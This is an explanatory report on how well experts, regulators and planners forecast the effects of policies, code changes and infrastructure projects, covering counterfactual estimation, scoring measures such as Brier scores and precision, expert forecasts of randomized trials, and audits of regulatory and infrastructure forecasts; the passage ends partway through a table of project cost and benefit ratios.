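# How well people forecast the effects of policy, software and technology changes, and what that means for checking AI impact assessments

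## What does it mean to forecast the effects of a change, and how is accuracy measured?

An impact assessment is a prediction of what a change will do. Governments publish impact assessments alongside bills and regulations. Programmers make them too, usually without calling them that, whenever they decide that an edit to shared code is safe to release. AI systems now write them, and an obvious way to check one is to ask a knowledgeable person whether it looks right. How useful that check is depends on how well people predict such effects. Researchers can measure this because they can now compare many past predictions about laws, code and machines with what happened.

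People forecast a change's cost, how long it will take, its scope (which people, firms or parts of a system it will reach) and its effect (how much it will change an outcome, such as the crime rate or the number of crashes). A forecast can be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, a new benefit can stay within budget and reach the intended households without reducing poverty. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, likewise has separate types of evaluation for impact and value for money.

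The forecasts considered here are of a change's scope and effects, including downstream effects, which are consequences beyond the change itself, such as a broken program elsewhere or a shift in people's behaviour. Cost forecasts are easier to score because someone eventually has to pay the bills and can add them up, while effects don't produce a similar record.

### The counterfactual

Suppose a city closes its centre to cars, and hospital admissions for asthma fall by 10% the next year. If a mild winter would have reduced them by 8% anyway, the closure accounts for only about 2 percentage points. A forecaster who said the closure would cut admissions by 10% was wrong, even though admissions did fall by 10%. Scoring a forecast of a change's effect therefore means estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the change.

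In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, the statistician Paul Holland (1986) sets out the difficulty in notation that researchers still use. For any unit *u* (a person, a school, a city), Yₜ(u) is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment and Y꜀(u) is the outcome if it does not. The effect on that unit is the difference, Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). A fourth-grader spends the year on either the new arithmetic programme or the old one, so only one of the two test scores can be observed. Holland calls the impossibility of observing both outcomes for the same unit the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

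The first of two ways around this is to assume that nothing else changes. Someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on has good reason to think the switch caused it, unless the lamp was already flickering. Software is often close to this case. A developer can run the same tests before and after an edit and attribute any difference to the edit, provided the rest of the machine stayed the same.

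The other way is to estimate the average effect over many units, T = E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), where E is the mean across the population. Each mean can be estimated from a different group of units. If the change is assigned at random, the groups don't differ systematically in any other way, so the difference between their means estimates the average treatment effect. This is a randomized trial, or an A/B test when the units are users of a software product. It can show that a programme raised children's scores by four points on average, but not how it affected any one child.

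When evaluators can't randomize, they look for a substitute for a randomized control group. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. For the car ban, that would be −10% in the city minus −8% in similar cities, or −2 percentage points. The UK government's *Test and Learn* guide describes the comparison group as a proxy for what would have happened without the change. If the other cities had a milder winter, the weather would bias the estimate and therefore the forecaster's score. A law that applies to a whole country on one day may leave no good comparison group, in which case a forecast of its effect may never get a reliable score.

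### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast gives the probability that something will happen. A conditional forecast gives the probability that it will happen if some other event does. A causal forecast states how much that event would change the outcome. People who want to know what a policy will do need a causal forecast, but they often use a conditional one without noticing.

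The pseudonymous blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, uses the example of a treaty to cut carbon emissions. In a version with invented numbers, the treaty has no effect. There are 100 equally likely futures, 50 with an economic boom and 50 with a slump. Emissions rise in 90% of the booms and 40% of the slumps. Governments are more willing to sign treaties during booms, so they sign in 40 of the booms and 10 of the slumps.

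| | Treaty signed | No treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | emissions rise in 36 of 40 | emissions rise in 9 of 10 |
| Slump | emissions rise in 4 of 10 | emissions rise in 16 of 40 |
| All futures | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |

The correct plain forecast is that emissions have a 65% chance of rising, and the correct conditional forecasts are 80% with the treaty and 50% without it. A reader who takes that 30-point gap as the treaty's effect will wrongly conclude that the treaty makes emissions more likely to rise, when imposing it in all 100 futures would still leave emissions rising in 65 of them. Dynomight points out that reverse causation can also mislead readers this way, since rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding a treaty.

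The conditional quantity is usually written P(Y | X) and the causal one P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that somebody sets X from outside. The later post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, also by dynomight, gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin has little effect.

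*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) passes on the suggestion that enough conditional forecasts add up to a causal one. It also reports that, about a year earlier, AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions than on plain ones. The suggestion works in the table, where the chance of a rise is 90% within booms and 40% within slumps, with or without the treaty, so the apparent effect disappears. But it works there because the table has only one hidden cause and its author knows what it is. In practice, dynomight objects, the forecaster must include every factor that influences both the decision and the outcome, and leave out every factor that the decision or the outcome affects. That is usually hard and sometimes impossible. The reliable solution is to make the decision at random, at least some of the time.

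*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that observers can check a conditional forecast only for the condition that comes about. If governments sign the treaty, nobody can ever score the forecast of what would have happened without it. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) avoid this problem in *ForecastBench-Sim* by using simulation. They copy a saved position in the strategy game Freeciv, change one thing, such as a civilization's form of government, and play the game forward to see the effect. Skill at forecasting a game with fixed rules may not carry over to legislation, and they do not claim that it does.

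### Measures of accuracy

A forecast can be right about the level of an outcome and wrong about the effect of a change on it, so the two need to be scored separately. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many came back. Economists predicted return rates of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% with $13 and 66% with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists predicted the return rate for the $94 wallets exactly, but they expected it to be 3 percentage points lower than for empty wallets, when it was 27 points higher. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) documents a similar problem in language models that simulate survey respondents, where closer matches to people's actual answers sometimes went with larger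 errors in the estimated effect.

The simplest score for effects is the **share of directions correct**, which is the number of forecasts with the right sign divided by the total number of forecasts. Someone who gets seven out of ten right scores 70%, which is better than a coin toss. But if eight of the ten changes helped, someone who always predicts "it will help" scores 80%. Evans and colleagues use a similar measure, the share of policy pairs in which forecasters ranked the better policy higher. Guessing would get half of the pairs right on average.

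**Correlation** measures whether larger forecasts go with larger effects. With forecasts *f*, actual effects *y*, and bars for their means, it is

r = Σ(f − f̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

and it runs from −1 to 1. **Mean absolute error** is the average size of the miss, Σ|f − y| / n. Misses of 2, 4 and 6 points average 4.

To average forecast errors across different outcomes, researchers need a common unit. They mostly use the **standard deviation** (SD), which measures how widely an outcome varies among people who did not get the change. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a gain of 4 points is 4/20 = 0.2 SD. For a yes-or-no outcome with base rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). People returned 39% of empty wallets, so the standard deviation is about 0.49, and the 18-percentage-point rise from adding $13 is 0.18/0.49, or roughly 0.37 SD. Most interventions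 have much smaller effects. *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) cites an average effect of 0.12 SD across 635 results from development programmes. An average forecast error of 0.1 SD is therefore nearly as large as the typical effect being forecast.

Correlation and error can disagree completely. Here are five invented interventions and a forecaster who ranks them perfectly while overestimating each one threefold.

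| Intervention | Actual effect (SD) | Forecast (SD) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Mean | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The forecasts all have the right direction, and their correlation with the actual effects is exactly 1. But their mean absolute error is 0.24 SD, twice the error from forecasting zero for all five programmes (0.12 SD). A charity with money for one programme could use these forecasts to pick the best one. A ministry that funds anything above 0.15 SD would approve four programmes, though only two have effects that large. The error is entirely bias, which means it goes in the same direction every time, so anyone who knew about it could correct it by dividing each forecast by three. Noise, which is error that scatters from case to case, can't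 be corrected this way.

Real forecasters show a milder form of the pattern. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that people overestimate treatment effects on average, but that the average forecast still predicts the actual effect quite well. Some of the overestimate may come from the range of the slider used to collect forecasts. When DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt used a slider that ran to 1.0 SD in each direction, forecasts averaged 0.21 SD, compared with 0.12 SD when it ran to 0.5 SD. Only one person using the narrower slider chose 0.5 SD, so the lower average did not come from the limit cutting off higher forecasts.

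Forecasts are scored against measured results, which are themselves estimates. A small trial can miss the true effect by a wide margin, and that error should not count against the forecaster. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, corrects for it by subtracting each result's squared standard error from the squared forecast error. If a forecast misses the result by 0.10 SD and the result's standard error is 0.08 SD, the corrected squared error is 0.0100 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, equivalent to a miss of 0.06 SD. The correction makes sense only as an average over many forecasts, because it can be negative for a single forecast that happens to land close to the measured result.

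The usual score for a probability forecast is the **Brier score**, (p − o)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. **Calibration** is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 50 events an 80% chance, about 40 should happen. Calibration applies to ranges as well. Vivalt asks for the 10th and 90th percentiles of each effect and checks whether 80% of results fall between them. A forecaster who knows little can be well calibrated by giving every proposal the base rate, which is the frequency of success among similar proposals, but those forecasts do not help anyone choose between the proposals.

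Scope forecasts need different measures because the forecaster is picking items from a list. Suppose 100 programs depend on a piece of shared code, and a developer flags 20 of them as at risk from an edit. The edit breaks 10 programs, 8 of which the developer had flagged.

- **Sensitivity**, also called **recall**, is the share of real breakages that the developer flagged: 8/10 = 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that were right: 8/20 = 40%.
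- **Specificity** is the share of unharmed programs that the developer left unflagged: 78/90 = 87%.

The developer classified 86 of the 100 programs correctly. A colleague who flagged none of them would have classified 90 correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of forecasting skill when breakage is rare.

### Which changes get a score

All of these measures describe only the changes that somebody managed to score, which are not a random sample of all changes. Proposals that nobody adopts never produce a result, and that alone distorts the record. If forecasters overestimate exactly as often as they underestimate, but an agency funds the proposals with the highest forecasts, the funded proposals will include more than their share of overestimates. The forecasters will then look too optimistic.

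More projects and questions drop out later. DellaVigna and Vivalt had forecasts for 100 research projects but results for only 66. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions drawn from the plans of 39 studies and ended with 1,459, mostly because the finished papers reported no single number that matched the question. Vivalt warns that studies with detailed public plans may be the easiest to forecast.

Early adopters also differ from late ones. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examined 111 randomized trials of one energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million American households. The first ten trials were sound experiments, but predictions from their detailed data substantially overstated the savings at the next 101 sites and were too high for nearly all of them. Utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded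 to it more strongly. Utilities also started with their heaviest energy users, so the effect shrank as the programme reached other customers.

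## How well do experts predict the results of policy trials?

Randomized trials are a good test of forecasters because the control group shows what would have happened without the intervention. Over the past decade, researchers have asked tens of thousands of people, many of them economists and other social scientists, to predict the results of trials. On average, the forecasters overestimated the effects. They were better at predicting which interventions would work best, especially when researchers averaged their forecasts.

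### Forecasts for 100 research projects

The largest record comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study and invite people to predict its results. Most of the predictions are of treatment effects, according to the World Bank blog Development Impact. Projects posted in 2024 included studies of ways to encourage households in Andalusia to use less water, a national financial education campaign in Italy and unconditional cash payments in Chicago.

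DellaVigna and Vivalt, who run the platform, analysed its first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a study's field made no difference. People who reported more confidence were less accurate, although most earlier research had found otherwise, as Vivalt (2025) pointed out in a thread about the paper. Because the platform can follow individuals from one study to the next, DellaVigna and Vivalt could trace the result to particular overconfident forecasters.

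On this evidence, choosing a specialist or someone who sounds sure of the answer would not make a check of an impact assessment more accurate. A ministry would probably look for both qualities when picking a checker.

A forecaster's track record is more useful. People who forecast well in one study tended to forecast well in others, consistently enough for DellaVigna and Vivalt to identify a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. The platform pays a panel to answer most of its surveys, and the panel was more accurate than other users. Practice alone probably doesn't explain this, since repeat forecasters outside the panel were not generally better. Panel members may be more motivated, or may have been better forecasters from the start.

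### How closely forecasts track results

*Predicting Experimental Results*, an earlier study by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018), shows how much averaging forecasts can help, though its task was much simpler. Online participants pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for 10 minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worked under one of 18 schemes, including piece rates, delayed payments, payments to charity and comparisons with other people's scores. The researchers told 208 academic experts the results for three schemes (no pay, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points) and asked them to forecast the average score under the other 15. The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and were more accurate than those of 96% of the individual experts.

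Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one economist forecasts 200 points too many and another 150 too few, their average misses by 25 points. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the forecasters share, and the economists shared some. When the researchers delayed the 1-cent payment by two weeks, the average score fell by 25 points, from 2,029 to 2,004. The economists had predicted a drop of 71 points, almost three times as large, according to a reanalysis by Bowen (2022) in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*.

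The typing experiment's correlation of 0.77 is unusually high. Evans and colleagues gathered 104 papers that report forecasts of social science results, with more than 3,000 outcomes and 41,000 forecasters. In a preliminary analysis, the correlation between average forecasts and standardized effects was 0.28. Those forecasts account for about 8% of the variation in results, compared with about 59% in the typing experiment, where each percentage is the square of the correlation.

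The two figures come from different tasks. In the typing experiment, experts forecast a single outcome and had three results to work from. The pooled correlation also depends on whether forecasters know that, say, a cash grant changes household spending more than a text message changes vaccination. Imprecise trials lower it further, because even a perfect forecast of the true effect would not match a noisy measurement of it. The lower figure is probably the better guide for comparing unlike proposals.

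Evans and colleagues also found that the average forecast for differences between groups was too high by a mean of 0.10 standard deviations and a median of 0.12, about the size of a typical effect.

Some of this optimism may come from how researchers choose which results to have forecast. A large share of the papers' authors collected forecasts after seeing their own results. Evans and colleagues suspect that authors are more eager to do this when an intervention has failed, because forecasts can show that the failure was a surprise. If so, forecasters who don't know about this selection will look more optimistic than they are. Consistent with this suspicion, measured effects were more concentrated around zero in papers whose authors had not registered their plans before seeing the results.

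### Nudge trials and megastudies

Forecasts of government nudge trials don't have this problem. A nudge is a small change in how an organization presents a choice, such as a reworded letter or a reminder, and a nudge unit is a team that designs and tests nudges. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos assembled 126 trials from two of the largest nudge units in the United States, including the ones that had failed. They asked 237 behavioural scientists from universities, non-profits, government agencies and nudge units to forecast the results of 14 of these trials, drawn at random. On average, the forecasters expected a nudge to increase the behaviour it was meant to encourage by 4.98 percentage points. The trials' average was 1.61 points, by Bowen's calculation. Because the trials were drawn at random, a preference for surprising failures can't explain why the average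 forecast was about three times the actual result.

Experience running nudge trials may make forecasts somewhat more accurate. Forecasters who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.20 points, compared with about 3.6 points for those who had run none, but Bowen could not rule out that this difference was due to chance. Even the most experienced group expected more than twice the actual effect.

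In a megastudy, researchers test many interventions at once on the same population, usually against one control group. This makes it convenient for testing forecasters, because the interventions they compare share the same goal. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tried 53 four-week programmes for getting members of the gym chain 24 Hour Fitness to exercise more. They asked 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies to forecast each programme's effect. On average, the practitioners forecast 2.5 extra visits a week, but the programmes produced about one extra visit every six weeks. Bowen found that the practitioners had significantly overestimated the effects of all 53 programmes. The gap is so large that some of them may have forecast total visits instead of extra ones.

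A second megastudy tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The forecasters were 24 professors and graduate students, most of them at leading business schools. They expected the messages to raise the vaccination rate by 4.5 percentage points on average, but the actual rise was 2.1 points.

Ranking the interventions was no easier in these two trials. Milkman and colleagues report that the practitioners failed to predict which gym programmes would be most effective. In the flu trial, the experts did not anticipate that the best messages would be those telling patients a vaccine was "waiting for you". Most of the interventions in each trial were close variants with small effects, so there was little difference between them to detect.

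### Choosing the better of two policies

Forecasters do better when the options are more varied. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, a paper by Otis presented at the Global Priorities Institute, used more than 9,000 forecasts by 863 experts, mainly economics faculty and PhD students. The forecasts covered seven large randomized trials, which ranged from cash transfers and psychotherapy in Kenya to mask-wearing nudges in the United States. Each trial had its own panel. Otis formed 161 pairs of policies and checked how often the policy with the higher forecast also had the larger measured effect.

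One pair of policies came from a Swedish trial to increase COVID-19 vaccination. A payment of about $24 raised vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine's safety and efficacy raised it by 0.7 points. Of the 52 experts who made forecasts, only 55% expected the payment to have the larger effect. Otis simulated crowds by drawing experts from the panel at random, with replacement, and averaging their forecasts for each policy. Crowds of ten picked the payment 95% of the time, and crowds of 30 almost always did.

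That is a much bigger improvement than voting could produce. If ten people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 62% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss. Unlike a vote, an average also reflects how large a difference each person expects, and the experts who favoured the payment presumably expected a bigger gap than those who favoured information. Some experts may also have predicted the same result for both policies, which would count as a wrong answer for an individual but wouldn't change which policy the average favoured.

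The results over all seven trials, with each trial weighted equally, were as follows.

| Who makes the forecast | Better policy chosen, all pairs | Better policy chosen, pairs with clearly different effects |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 65% | not reported |
| Average of 10 experts | 82% | 88% |
| Average of 30 experts | 86% | 92% |

"Clearly different" here means the difference between the two measured effects was statistically significant at the 10% level. Noisy trial results can put two similar policies in the wrong order, and this may have happened in some of the remaining pairs. The 86% therefore probably slightly understates how often the crowds chose the truly better policy.

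Otis explained that larger crowds are not automatically more accurate. As a simulated crowd grows, its choice converges on the one implied by the whole panel's average, so if that choice is wrong, larger crowds will be wrong more often. Aggregation improved the overall results in each of the seven trials, but seven panels are a small sample, and the 161 pairs overlap heavily because the same policy appears in several of them.

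Evans and colleagues tried a similar exercise on their own collection of studies, with less encouraging results. They compared six ways of combining the forecasts for a pair of policies, including the mean, the median, the most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts, and the share of forecasters who preferred each policy. Only some of the methods beat random guessing. They describe forecasters' performance on certain tasks as weak to moderate. So a crowd that chooses correctly nearly nine times out of ten may be closer to the best case than to the typical one.

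Small groups of forecasters seem to give most of the benefit of larger ones. In Evans and colleagues' tentative results, most of the gain in accuracy from averaging comes from the first five forecasters. In Otis's data, going from one expert to ten adds 17 percentage points, and the next 20 experts add only 4.

### Is "no effect" a better forecast?

Bowen draws a much bleaker conclusion from some of the same studies. Bowen compared the individual forecasts of 640 behavioural scientists, taken from five datasets, with very simple rules. For the gym, flu and nudge-unit trials, the rule was to predict that nothing has any effect, and it had smaller errors than the scientists in all three.

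For the typing experiment, Bowen's rule used only the three results that the economists had seen. It drew straight lines between them to estimate the score for any other scheme from a participant's expected pay, which amounts to assuming that delays, risk, framing and social comparison have no effect. The economists' forecasts were no more accurate than the rule's. One version of the rule, which treated money earned for the Red Cross the same as a participant's own pay, had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the economists', although the difference could have been due to chance.

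These results seem to contradict the finding that experts' forecasts are informative. One possible explanation is that Bowen scored individuals, while DellaVigna, Pope and Otis emphasize average forecasts. In the typing experiment, the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts, so a rule that is as accurate as the typical economist may still be less accurate than the economists' average.

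For the other three trials, Bowen's figures allow a rough check. If forecasters overestimate a set of effects by *b* on average, the mean squared error of their average forecast over those effects is at least *b*², because averaging more forecasts doesn't remove the shared overestimate. In the nudge-unit trials, *b* is 3.37 percentage points, so the minimum score for the average forecast is 3.37², or about 11.4. The table compares this minimum with the scores Bowen reports. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row because the rows use different units.

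| Trial | Individual experts | Floor for the experts' average | "No effect" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits | 6.02 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
| Flu vaccination | 64.24 | 5.8 | 4.80 |
| Nudge units | 54.59 | 11.4 | 7.48 |

Averaging the experts' forecasts could remove most of their error in the flu trial, where they disagreed widely, but little of it in the gym trial, where nearly all of them were wrong in the same direction. In all three trials, the lowest error that averaging could reach is no lower than the error from predicting zero effect, although in the flu trial the two are close enough that the uncertainty in Bowen's estimates could reverse their order. So even a crowd of experts predicts the size of a nudge's effects no better than a rule of always predicting zero.

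The difference between predicting the sizes of effects and ranking them explains more of the disagreement. A rule that predicts zero for every policy can't be used to tell which of two policies is better, which is the question Otis's crowds answered well. The two findings are compatible, as with the hypothetical forecaster in the earlier example, who ranked five interventions perfectly but got the sizes of their effects badly wrong.

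Experts show the same pattern when they predict whether published psychology findings will replicate, meaning hold up in a repeat experiment. They can partly tell strong studies from weak ones, but they expect too many to succeed. In Bowen's data, 76 psychologists gave the average study a 54% chance of replicating, when the true figure was about 32%. Their Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Evans and colleagues looked across several such projects and found a correlation of 0.47 between the average survey forecast and whether a study replicated. The correlation was 0.54 for prediction markets, in which participants trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates.

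The "no effect" rule also did well because these trials tested nudges, which mostly have small effects, so a forecast of zero is usually close. But the rule would have missed the Swedish payment's effect by 4 percentage points, and Vivalt found that language models forecasting a wider range of economics trials had much smaller errors than a forecast of zero. Bowen does not believe the rule is true, only that it is "much less wrong" than what behavioural scientists currently believe. Bowen suggests starting from the assumption of no effect and adjusting from there.

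Bowen's result matters more for someone deciding whether a small behavioural intervention is worth its cost, because an expert's unadjusted estimate is likely to be several times too high. Someone choosing which of several quite different programmes to test first has good reason to average the views of five or ten experts.

### What policymakers expect

Most of these forecasters are researchers, but policymakers usually make the decisions. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to compare policymakers, policy practitioners and researchers. Policymakers expected more positive results from development programmes than the other two groups did, and were more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Since researchers overestimate effects on average, the policymakers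 were probably further from the truth, but this inference is tentative because it combines separate studies of different programmes.

Seeing evidence did not fully correct people's beliefs. When Vivalt and Coville showed participants the results of impact evaluations, participants changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news. They also paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how precisely a trial measured an effect. A favourable result from a small, imprecise trial could therefore change their beliefs about as much as the same result from a large one.

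Governments also adopt plausible policies without finding out whether they work. Most American states offer small financial incentives to open a college savings account, on the theory that a modest reward offsets the trouble of signing up. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, nobody had tested this theory in an experiment. When researchers did, the incentives did not increase participation.

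Local policymakers were similarly over-optimistic about a larger community development programme in Sierra Leone, which gave villages money for local projects and tried to make their decision-making more inclusive. Katherine Casey and colleagues asked academics, policymakers and students to forecast its effects, an exercise that Otis described in an early workshop report. When the researchers returned 11 years after the programme's launch, they found lasting gains in local public goods.

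### From trials to large reforms

The Sierra Leone study is unusual in covering more than a decade. The typing experiment lasted 10 minutes and the gym programmes four weeks. Forecasts of such short interventions are weak evidence of how well people predict effects that build up or fade over years as people adapt to a new rule or find ways around it.

Researchers in these studies also tell forecasters what the intervention is, who will receive it and which outcome will be measured. Someone assessing a bill must first work out which outcomes might change. A forecaster could estimate very accurately how a reminder letter affects tax payments without ever thinking that it would also prompt many phone calls to the tax office. If the survey asks only about payments, missing the calls doesn't lower the forecaster's measured accuracy. Because forecasters never have to list the effects themselves,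 the accuracy figures above measure how well they estimate effects that somebody else has identified, rather than sensitivity.

An expert could forecast a trial perfectly and still be badly wrong about the same policy at national scale. One of the trials in Otis's collection studied wage subsidies and training for women in Jordan. Suppose such a trial gives subsidies to a few hundred graduates, and more of them find jobs than in the control group. If the government then subsidized every graduate, they would compete with one another for the same vacancies, and total employment might barely rise. Unlike a text message, which is the same wherever it is sent, a reform also depends on budgets, courts and the officials who carry it out.

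Some of these differences may make reforms easier to predict. Researchers tend to run trials on questions without an obvious answer, as Bowen notes, so the forecasters in these studies may have faced unusually difficult problems. Some reforms are large enough that at least the direction of their direct effect is easy to predict. Most economists could predict whether doubling the tax on cigarettes would reduce sales, for example. Otis's crowds were also more accurate when the policies had clearly different effects, which should be more common among major reforms than among versions of a text message.

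Even a longer or more generous trial differs from a permanent national policy. Vivalt and colleagues used the prediction platform to collect forecasts for an American study that gave people $1,000 a month for three years. That is a large intervention by the standards of this research, but the recipients knew the money would stop, most of their neighbours didn't receive it, and nobody had to raise taxes to fund it nationwide.

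## How accurate are official impact assessments of laws and projects?

Official impact assessments cover large reforms and building projects that are hard to test in a trial, and the people who write them often work for the body that wants the change. Researchers have compared the predictions in some of these assessments with what happened. Officials overestimated the benefits of a change more often than they underestimated them. Regulators tended to overestimate the cost of their rules, while promoters of railways and dams underestimated construction costs.

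### Regulations

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared predicted and actual costs for 28 regulations, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. The responsible agencies overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of three.

An earlier version of the study, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covers 25 rules in more detail. The researchers asked more than 50 experts to suggest rules. They included a rule if the agency had published a cost estimate and someone, usually an independent analyst, had later estimated the actual cost in detail. They counted a prediction as accurate if the result was within 25% of it or within the agency's range.

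| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The first row comes closest to a forecast of the rule's effect. Regulators got the reduction about right for 10 of the 23 rules with a clear result. For the rest, they overestimated it about twice as often as they underestimated it.

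That optimism helps explain why total costs were lower than forecast. As Harrington and colleagues point out, a rule that firms partly ignore costs less than planned and also achieves less. When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, industry spent far less than the agency had forecast, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Judged on cost alone, the agency's forecast would look too pessimistic.

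Whether a cost estimate looks too high or too low can even depend on how the auditor measures cost. In one of the study's invented examples, an agency expects 100 plants to cut their emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per plant. There turn out to be 200 plants, each initially emitting 50 units a day, and compliance costs $100,000 per plant.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 |
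| Total cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total reduction (units a day) | 7,500 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit of daily reduction | $2,667 | $4,000 |

The agency overestimated the cost per plant, underestimated the cost per unit and got the total exactly right.

Some errors came from misjudging what would have happened without the policy. Forecasters assessing the 1990 US limits on sulphur dioxide did not foresee that railway deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the limits. In other cases, forecasters judged this correctly but misjudged the effects of the policy itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) slightly underestimated the cost of repairing cars that failed its emissions inspections, and greatly overestimated how much the repairs would reduce emissions.

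People also adapt to rules in ways that forecasters miss. Before American regulators set a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took steps to protect their herds and had to destroy only three cows. Adaptation can make a policy more effective than expected, too. Two of the four rules whose effects regulators underestimated were driving charges in Singapore and Bergen.

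The sample overrepresents rules that leave room for this kind of adaptation. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradeable pollution permits, which were rare in regulation generally. Agencies overestimated costs for seven of those eight. If all seven are among the 12 overestimates of unit cost, as the study implies, agencies overestimated unit costs for only five of the other 17 rules, about as many as they underestimated. So agencies may not tend to overestimate unit costs for ordinary regulations.

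Procedure can also push the estimates up. Agencies often soften a rule shortly before they publish it, without updating the cost estimate. Firms are more likely to object to estimates that are too low than to ones that are too high, so the low ones get corrected more often. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of EPA water pollution rules in the 1970s. The affected industries wrote most of the comments on those rules, and the EPA loosened the rules and raised the cost estimates between the first draft and the final version.

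#### Costs that the assessments leave out

The audit covers only the costs that agencies tried to predict. Assessments usually omit indirect costs, such as investment that firms abandon or customers who switch to other products. Simulations of the whole economy suggest that these effects make the long-run cost of regulation 30–50% higher than the direct cost. If a rule's direct cost is $100 million and the agency predicted $125 million, the audit would count the prediction as roughly accurate. But if the simulations are right, the full cost is $130–150 million and the agency's figure is too low.

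Those simulations are themselves uncertain. Harrington and colleagues noted in 1999 that nobody had tested such models against real outcomes and that doing so might be impossible.

Agencies can also misjudge which activities a rule covers. In three of five hazardous waste rules that other researchers examined, the EPA left out the cost of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps, partly because it was unsure whether the rules applied to them. The rules did apply, and the EPA later exempted these items, saving an estimated $200 million. Estimating the cost per ton more carefully for the wastes the EPA had included would not have revealed the omission.

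#### Have regulators improved?

Regulators' forecasts of effects seem to have improved, though the sample is small. Agencies overestimated the pollution reduction for four of the five federal rules issued before 1981. Of the 13 later rules, they overestimated it for five and were accurate for seven. Their unit cost estimates showed no similar improvement.

Later work has concentrated on why predictions are wrong. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) covers peer-reviewed studies of 13 major EPA rules. Most of those studies examine how firms chose to comply, and only some give evidence about parts of the cost per unit. Knowing how firms complied is still useful, because an agency that expects the wrong method will probably get both the cost and the effect wrong. For example, OSHA expected firms to meet its workplace lead standard by re-engineering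 their plants. Firms mostly gave workers protective gear instead, and several years later the air in the plants still contained extremely high levels of lead.

### Railways, roads and dams

The evidence on infrastructure comes mainly from a database that the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues have built over more than two decades. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) analysed 2,062 public investments in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They covered eight types of project and included every one for which they could get data they considered reliable. They compared each project's final construction cost and its benefits in the first year of operation with the forecasts on which officials had based the decision to build. They measured benefits in the unit the planners had chosen, such as passengers for a railway.

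In the table, 1.00 would mean that the average result matched the forecast.

| Type of project | Actual ÷ forecast cost | Actual ÷ forecast benefit | Projects with benefit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 84 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 74 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 23 |
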